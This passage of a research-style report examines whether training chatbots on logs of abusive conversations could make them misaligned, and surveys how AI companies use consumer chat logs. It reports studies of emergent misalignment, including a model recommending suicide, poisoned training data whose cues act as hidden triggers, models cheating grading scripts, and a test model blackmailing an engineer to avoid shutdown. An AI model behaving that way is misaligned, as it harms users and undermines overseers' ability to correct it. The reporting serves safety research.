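The bad replies in these experiments harmed people who had asked for honest help, whereas Salmani and Lewis's simulated user had asked for the harmful material. A model that learned from the replies to that user would probably become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but it would not necessarily start giving harmful replies to people who hadn't asked for them.

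Wang and colleagues tested a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and dangerous instructions. About 7% of its answers were misaligned, but these fell into a few narrow areas, and the model was not broadly malicious.

The misalignment in those narrow areas was serious, though. In about half of the misaligned answers, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Wang and colleagues think this behavior spread from the training in compliance. Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data raised the misalignment score to up to three times its original level, mostly because the model gave more answers of the same kinds. Training a model to comply with everyone can therefore make it dangerous to people who never asked for anything harmful.

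Placating an angry user with a false answer may be worse training data than an angry reply, even though a toxicity filter would catch only the angry one. If the insulted model in the ibuprofen example wrongly said the combination was safe, the exchange would look much like the bad health advice in Wang and colleagues' data, because the user wanted accurate information. If the model snapped back, the insult would be an obvious reason for its anger, and it might learn only to be short-tempered with rude people. No experiment described here directly compares the two kinds of reply.

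A test for emergent misalignment could also miss milder changes. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a model that became curt, defensive or overly apologetic with everyone would not count as misaligned.

### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers in training sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% were insecure code. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the models still passed the misalignment tests.

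Bad replies are unlikely to make up as much as 25% of an ordinary log. Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 conversations, a hostile user presses the model for six replies, half of them bad. If the other conversations have three good replies each, 300 of roughly 30,000 replies are bad, or about 1%. If 500 of the conversations are hostile, the share is nearly 5%. These figures are invented, and a service that attracts trolls could have a higher share.

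Training on real mistakes may also do less damage than training on deliberate ones. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public software projects, wrong answers to math problems, and flawed questions and answers on other subjects, all written by people. After excluding models that had become incoherent, they found that fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. The toxic persona feature was not very active either.

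The incoherent versions gave some misaligned answers, but versions trained on good human-written data did too, so the mistakes were not the main cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of human writing partly caused the problem. When GPT-4o lightly reworded four of the datasets, models trained on the reworded data were more coherent and less misaligned.

This makes it hard to predict the effect of training on a deployment log. The log's replies are in a chatbot's own style, like the artificial bad advice, but most of the bad ones are probably honest mistakes, like those in the human data. The evidence on reinforcement learning doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because there too the grader consistently rewarded wrong answers.

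Good data can also reverse the damage. Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on secure ones. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used a similar amount of correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

The repair was less complete than it appears from these figures. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behavior remained above their original levels. Training on good health advice suppressed the broader malicious behavior, but the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

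A log resembles this mixture because most of its conversations are polite and most of the replies in them are good. Those replies should help keep a model's general behavior good. They do less to correct its behavior under abuse because they include no examples of it. Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehavior on questions resembling the bad data could persist even after further training on good data. If a log did harm a model, the most likely result would therefore be bad behavior mainly with hostile users.

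### When good data strengthens bad data

Clean data can help a model learn bad behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on "poisoned" examples that always contained a particular cue. These examples had little effect by themselves, but when the researchers added clean examples of the same kind of task without the cue, the models learned the unwanted behavior and showed it when the cue was present.

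In one experiment, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird in the poisoned examples and received an outdated one from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, James or Alice received a name still in use. Training on outdated bird names can make a model talk like a person from the 19th century on other subjects. Qwen3-8B talked this way in 8.1% of its replies to Michael after training on 600 poisoned examples alone. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the figure to 71.9%, but the model rarely talked this way to users with other names.

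Another experiment came closer to emergent misalignment. The poisoned examples were replies that cheated on simple tasks, for instance by following the literal wording of a grading rule while ignoring its purpose. They came with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. This is inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues had used to keep a model from learning to be toxic by default. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction.

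The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers that Qwen3-8B gave to general questions.

| Training data | With the cheating instruction | With a normal instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | Similar |
| Poisoned examples only | 6.7 | Similar |
| 20% poisoned, 80% clean | 15.7 | 4.5 |

The instruction kept the problem out of ordinary conversations, as intended, but it also became a trigger. A similar instruction that was not in the training data and did not mention cheating raised the rate to 9.5%.

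Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned examples, the cue and the task always appear together, so a model cannot tell which of them goes with the bad behavior. It mostly attributes the behavior to the task, and little of it then shows up in conversations about other things. The clean examples show that the task alone doesn't call for it, which leaves the cue. The share of the unwanted trait that a model shows when it meets the cue is

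L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the bad replies to the task and to the cue, respectively, and a is much smaller than c.

Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With 100 poisoned examples, L is about 6% even with the matched clean data. Diluting the bad data therefore increases the effect only if there is enough of it. Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples in one of their experiments with 100,000 clean ones.

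In a deployment log, abusive language could be the cue and polite conversations could be the clean examples. The bots that Weeks and colleagues trained at low injection rates learned a similar pattern.

The cue Clarke and colleagues used was not hostile language, though, and every example containing it was bad. Replies in real hostile conversations are more mixed. In the BlenderBot 3 log, crowdworkers judged only 2.4% of the bot's replies in adversarial conversations to be inappropriate. If most replies to abuse are acceptable, abuse is a poor predictor of a bad reply, and training on the whole log should mostly teach the model to behave acceptably under abuse.

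The balance could be very different for a model that usually gives in. By the sixth reply, between 39% and 62% of the replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversations were unsafe. In conversations like these, a long series of demands would predict a bad reply quite well. The important figure for a developer is therefore the share of replies to hostile users that are bad, which can be high even when few replies in the whole log are bad.

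Training a test model on the hostile conversations alone could also miss the risk, because the problem might appear only once the polite conversations were added. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and data they had built for the purpose, so their results show what can happen but not how often it does.

### Good replies to difficult users

If the harm comes from the model's replies, a developer could keep the hostile messages as context and train the model on better replies, as Meta did with BlenderBot. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tried something similar with four newer open models, though the users in that study were blunt and skeptical, not abusive.

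Earlier researchers had found that training a model to be warm can make it more sycophantic. Cheung and Yang suspected that such training also makes a model more willing to help with harmful requests, because the friendly conversations in the training data rarely show warmth and disagreement together. They had GPT-4o rewrite real chatbot conversations in three ways. One version made only the replies warmer, another made only the users blunter, and the third made the users blunter and gave them warm, calming replies.

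Each version had about 3,000 examples. After fine-tuning, Cheung and Yang gave the models 300 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the models appeared to comply with.

| Training data | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 95.7 | 40.3 | 60.7 |
| Warm replies | 51.7 | 56.3 | 49.0 | 36.0 |
| Blunt users, original replies | 18.0 | 22.3 | 35.7 | 32.3 |
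| Blunt users, warm and calming replies | 42.3 | 27.7 | 41.3 | 26.7 |

All four models complied less often after training on blunt users and calming replies than after training on warm replies alone. After Cheung and Yang corrected for making four comparisons, the difference was clearly larger than chance only for Llama. SmolLM3 and Qwen still complied slightly more often than before any training. On a second set of harmful prompts, training on blunt users and calming replies gave better results than training on warm replies for three of the models, but worse results for Qwen.

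Three of the models resisted harmful requests best after training on conversations in which the users had been made blunter and the replies left unchanged. This suggests that training on conversations with difficult users does no harm if the replies are reasonable. But Cheung and Yang did not train a model on the original conversations, so some of the gain may have come from the replies rather than the blunter users. They also do not say whether they trained the models on the users' messages as well as the replies.

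The measure of compliance is also weak. Cheung and Yang counted a model as complying if its answer contained none of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A model that had learned to apologize more would look safer even if it then complied. They also measured warmth and general knowledge, but not how the models treated abusive users, so the experiment doesn't show whether blunt users changed the models' manners.

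They repeated the test with 1,000 mental-health conversations, where users are more likely to be upset and a bad answer does more harm. Again, blunt users and calming replies led to less harmful compliance than warm replies alone, on both sets of prompts and in all four models. Qwen still complied with 66% of the first set of requests, up from 51% before training.

In a different setting, Anthropic has studied what makes a reply good enough to train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a model faces a fictional dilemma and can, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar situations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the replies also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell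 to about 3%.

Training worked even better with examples that were less similar to the test, in which a user faced a difficult ethical decision and the assistant gave careful advice. These brought the rate down to about 1% with 3 million tokens, while the examples that resembled the test needed about 85 million. The model also did better on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the replies was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%.

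Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehavior came from a gap in training. Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on patterns from its original training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Similarly, a model with little training on long hostile conversations might respond to abuse the way people in its training text do. If so, deleting every hostile conversation from the training data would leave a similar gap. Training on a calm reply that explains why a pharmacist's advice still matters might fill that gap better than training on a stock change of subject, though Kutasov and colleagues did not test abusive users.

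Success of this kind may be unusual. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few bad replies easily change a model's whole character. One possible explanation is that the effects of training spread widely when it strengthens a type of character the model has already learned well, such as a villain or its usual helpful character, and spread less when the aim is to build something more specific.

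On that view, 120 good examples could undo emergent misalignment because they only had to restore the model's usual character. Patience under abuse may be harder to teach. A developer would probably need examples of calm replies to insults, threats, goading and manipulation, and would have to test the model on each kind of abuse separately.

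## What AI companies do with conversation logs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all train on some consumer conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic explain how they remove personal data from these chats, but neither has published a rule for chats in which the user abuses the model. The two companies may well filter abusive chats without saying so, since a company has little reason to describe that step on a privacy page.

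### Whose conversations the companies train on

OpenAI trains on conversations from the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT by default, according to its *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" and still keep their chat history. OpenAI dated one statement of its policy March 13, 2026, but most of its help pages show only how recently they were edited, so it is hard to tell when a rule changed.

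Until 2025, Anthropic trained on Claude chats only if the user had switched training on. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (Anthropic, 2025) presented the new training setting as a choice. New users would make it at signup, and existing users had to make it to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) called this a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allowed training unless a user disabled the setting. Users still had this control under the privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

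Business customers get different terms. By default, OpenAI does not train on conversations from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare, or on anything that passes through its API, which developers use to build its models into their own products. Anthropic also excludes commercial customers' chats unless they join a partner program, otherwise opt in or send feedback. Many people who lose their temper with a chatbot are probably talking to a company's customer-service bot. If that bot uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's API, the API provider does not train on the conversation by default, but the company running the bot could train its own model on it.

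The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules. The retention periods come mainly from OpenAI help pages and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, all of which are undated.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Training on by default | Training unless the user turns it off |
| Business and API use | No training by default | No training by default |
| Chats the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, unless already de-identified or needed for security or legal reasons | Gone from storage within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions |
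| Chats in training data | As long as "reasonably necessary" | Up to 5 years |
| Chats with a rated reply | Possible training on the whole chat, even after an opt-out | The same; storage for up to 5 years |
| Chats flagged for safety | No general rule on training | Possible training, even after an opt-out; storage for up to 2 years |
| Temporary or incognito chats | No training; storage for up to 30 days | No training |
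| Latest dated policy | March 13, 2026 | July 8, 2026 |

Deleting a conversation does not undo its effect on a model that has already trained on it. Anthropic warns that when a user turns off the training setting, their chats stay in any training run already under way. Anthropic says in its notice on model training that it may reuse the same material for newer models. A conversation it stores for five years could therefore influence several versions of Claude.

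It is less clear what the other three companies do with their logs. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), Google stores conversations with its chatbot Gemini and trains on them, but users can delete chats or turn some features off. In 2025, Google saved Gemini chats for 18 months by default, and for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. It also promised Workspace business customers that it would not train on their data without permission.

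Companies that offer general-purpose models in the European Union must publish a summary of their training data, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists user data among the sources they have to cover. Meta, xAI and OpenAI all report user data as a source in their summaries. Google answered only three of the six questions about sources. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on Europeans' exchanges with its assistant unless they objected. In 2024, the social network X, where many people use xAI's chatbot Grok, added a setting that allowed training on users' posts and Grok conversations, and turned it on for everyone. These Meta and X policies may have changed since.

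### Rated and flagged conversations

Rating one reply can make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. If such a user insults a chatbot for ten messages and then gives its last reply a thumbs-down, the company may train on all ten insults and the model's responses. People with strong feelings about a reply are the most likely to bring an otherwise private conversation into the log this way, and some of them will be angry.

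Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it separates feedback from the user's ID and does not combine it with that person's other conversations. OpenAI also disconnects conversations from accounts before training on them. This protects users' privacy, but it could interfere with user-level troll filters and limits on votes per user, which both depend on knowing who sent what. A company could apply these safeguards before it removes the IDs, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said whether it does.

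Anthropic says it may use flagged chats to better detect violations of its rules, including by training models for its Safeguards team. Those models learn to recognize harmful messages and do not talk to users, so training them on abuse would not make Claude ruder. But Anthropic's notice on model training lists flagged chats as a source for its language models without limiting this use to the Safeguards team's models, so it is unclear whether Anthropic also trains Claude on them.

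Anthropic's automated systems look for violations of its usage policy, so many hostile conversations may never be flagged. For example, someone who calls Claude useless while asking for help with a spreadsheet has not obviously violated the policy. Anthropic treats unflagged conversations like any other chat.

OpenAI's opt-out has a narrower exception. The company may train on sessions in Daybreak, a program that gives approved users access for sensitive work, even if those users have turned training off. It says this helps it strengthen safeguards against misuse of its models in cyberattacks.

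A company can also store conversations for safety without training on them. From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required all prompts to its most capable models, including those from businesses, to be stored for 30 days (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). It gave safety work as the reason, and the requirement did not make the prompts training data. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months later, after business customers objected, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

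### Personal data, harmful content and quality

When a company says it filters its data, it may mean that it removes personal information, removes harmful material, or picks out the best examples. These steps can give different results for the same conversation. The message "You useless machine" contains no personal information and isn't illegal, so it would pass a privacy filter and a filter for illegal content. If the model responded by withdrawing good medical advice, the exchange would still be a bad example to train on.

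Both companies say the most about how they handle personal data. OpenAI separates chats from accounts and filters out identifying information, and Anthropic uses automated tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data". These measures would not reduce the abuse in a log. If a user insulted both the model and a named colleague in one message, a privacy filter might remove the colleague's name but leave the insults.

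AI companies' statements about filtering out harmful content mostly concern data other than chats. OpenAI says it removes hate speech, adult content and spam, but it says this in a passage about public web pages. In its EU summary for GPT-5.5, it mentions quality and safety filtering in the part on public datasets. OpenAI could apply the same filters to chats, but these passages don't show that it does.

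Anthropic's wording is broader. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, dated July 23, 2026, confirms that the company trained the model on some user conversations. It also says Anthropic removes illegal content from the training corpus through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". This presumably applies to the conversations too, but insulting a chatbot is not generally illegal. The system card for Claude Fable 5, a report published with the model in June 2026, says Anthropic used several filtering methods throughout training, including "classification". A classifier could be used to detect abuse, spam or badly written text, and Anthropic doesn't specify which.

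The EU form partly explains this omission. It has a question about how a company removes illegal content, but none about lawful abuse. Companies can add other information in an optional box, where Anthropic wrote "Not applicable". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated September 2, also applies to all later releases of that model, so OpenAI can go a long time without describing its data again.

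Outside researchers have criticized how little the companies reveal. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI grades between D+ and C+. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford, told ABC News that outsiders don't know what data the companies remove or how they try to clean it. A company that publishes nothing about abusive chats might delete all of them or train on all of them.

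Choosing examples by quality probably affects a model's character most, because it determines which replies the model learns to give. In its notice on model training, Anthropic describes a stage in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and human reviewers judge their quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. If the prompt came from a hostile conversation, the reviewers could favor the calmest useful answer, regardless of what the user thought of the original reply. Anthropic does not say how many of these prompts come from real chats, or whether any are abusive.

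Meta has published more about this step, in research papers rather than privacy policies. But the account by Nie and colleagues covers one series of chatbots, so it doesn't show how Meta treats every log it collects.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

On September 14, 2026, the news site 404 Media reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). The contractors could see whole conversations, and their job was to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. The documents showed them training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and not to present itself as human-like.

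Other outlets repeated these findings. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) takes its account of the project from Cox and adds an analysis of European privacy law, so it does not independently confirm the findings. Constantin reports that the contractors could not see usernames but could see a summary of the chatbot's memories of the user, which sometimes indicated where the person might live. OpenAI first runs the conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which the company acknowledges can miss personal details.

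OpenAI says on a help page that authorized staff and outside service providers may read users' content to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review, which according to Constantin covers only users who have allowed training. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

These contractors can correct a user's judgment in the conversations they read. Suppose a chatbot answers the question about ibuprofen carefully, the user calls the answer useless, and the chatbot politely repeats its advice. The user might give that reply a thumbs-down, but a contractor could rate it highly. A contractor told to penalize sycophancy would presumably also mark down a reply that groveled and dropped the warning. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI rewarded its model partly for earning users' approval.

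But a few hundred people can't screen the whole log. If 500 contractors each reviewed 100 conversations a day, five days a week, they would read 250,000 a week. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so even if each had only one conversation a week, the contractors would read about one in 3,600.

The contractors' ratings could still have a much wider effect if OpenAI used them to train a reward model, which could then score millions of other replies. With BlenderBot, a small number of paid judgments had been more useful than all the users' votes. The leak confirms that people evaluate logged replies before training, but Cox and Constantin do not report how OpenAI picked the conversations, whether contractors could reject abusive ones, or how much weight OpenAI gave their ratings.

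### When Claude ends the conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its models a way to end abusive conversations in its consumer apps. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* reserves the feature for extreme cases of persistent harm or abuse. Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user had failed, or when the user asked it to end the chat. Anthropic told Claude not to end a conversation if someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

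The main reason Anthropic gave was the possible welfare of the model, not the protection of its training data. It said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status, but wanted to take precautions with little downside in case it did. In pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 had shown what Anthropic called a pattern of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. Anthropic said the feature was also relevant to alignment and safeguards.

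Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it would train on the conversations Claude ended. Unless it made an exception, its usual rules would apply, and a chat could become training data if the user had allowed training or rated a reply. Anthropic encouraged users surprised by an ending to click thumbs up or thumbs down or send feedback, and any of these would make the conversation available for training.

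The feature could change the log even if Anthropic never trained on the ending. The simulated users in Salmani and Lewis's experiment got progressively worse replies as they persisted, and a conversation that stops early contains fewer such replies. But the feature does not remove the bad replies that came before the ending, and users can start a new chat straight away or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

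If Anthropic did train on these chats, Claude could learn when to end a conversation. Rewarding that decision in the right cases might teach it to set limits calmly, but rewarding it too freely could make it abandon people who are swearing because they are frustrated or frightened. Users' votes would be a poor guide, because few users would approve of Claude ending a conversation after an argument.

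### Should developers leave abusive conversations out?

Deleting abusive conversations makes most sense if the old model handled them badly. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, about half of the sixth replies were unsafe. If the same were true of all the replies in a log of hostile conversations, deleting the log would remove roughly as many good replies as bad ones, and a developer in a hurry might accept losing the good ones.

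By contrast, deleting all the adversarial conversations from the BlenderBot 3 log would have removed about 32 good replies for every inappropriate one, including examples of the bot staying civil when provoked.

A developer can also keep the hostile messages as context and replace the bad replies, which worked well for Meta and for Cheruvu and colleagues. This takes more work than deleting the whole conversation, and someone may have to read the abuse to judge the replies, but it seems the better choice for a company that already pays people to rate conversations.

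Broad deletion would also remove conversations with users who aren't trolls. Some users swear because the model has failed them several times, and others because they are in serious trouble. A model that never trained on their conversations might be pleasant with calm users but clumsy with the people who most need a careful answer. A company that excludes these chats from training can still use some of them to test its next model, if its privacy rules allow that.

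Selecting good replies is not a complete safeguard either. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.
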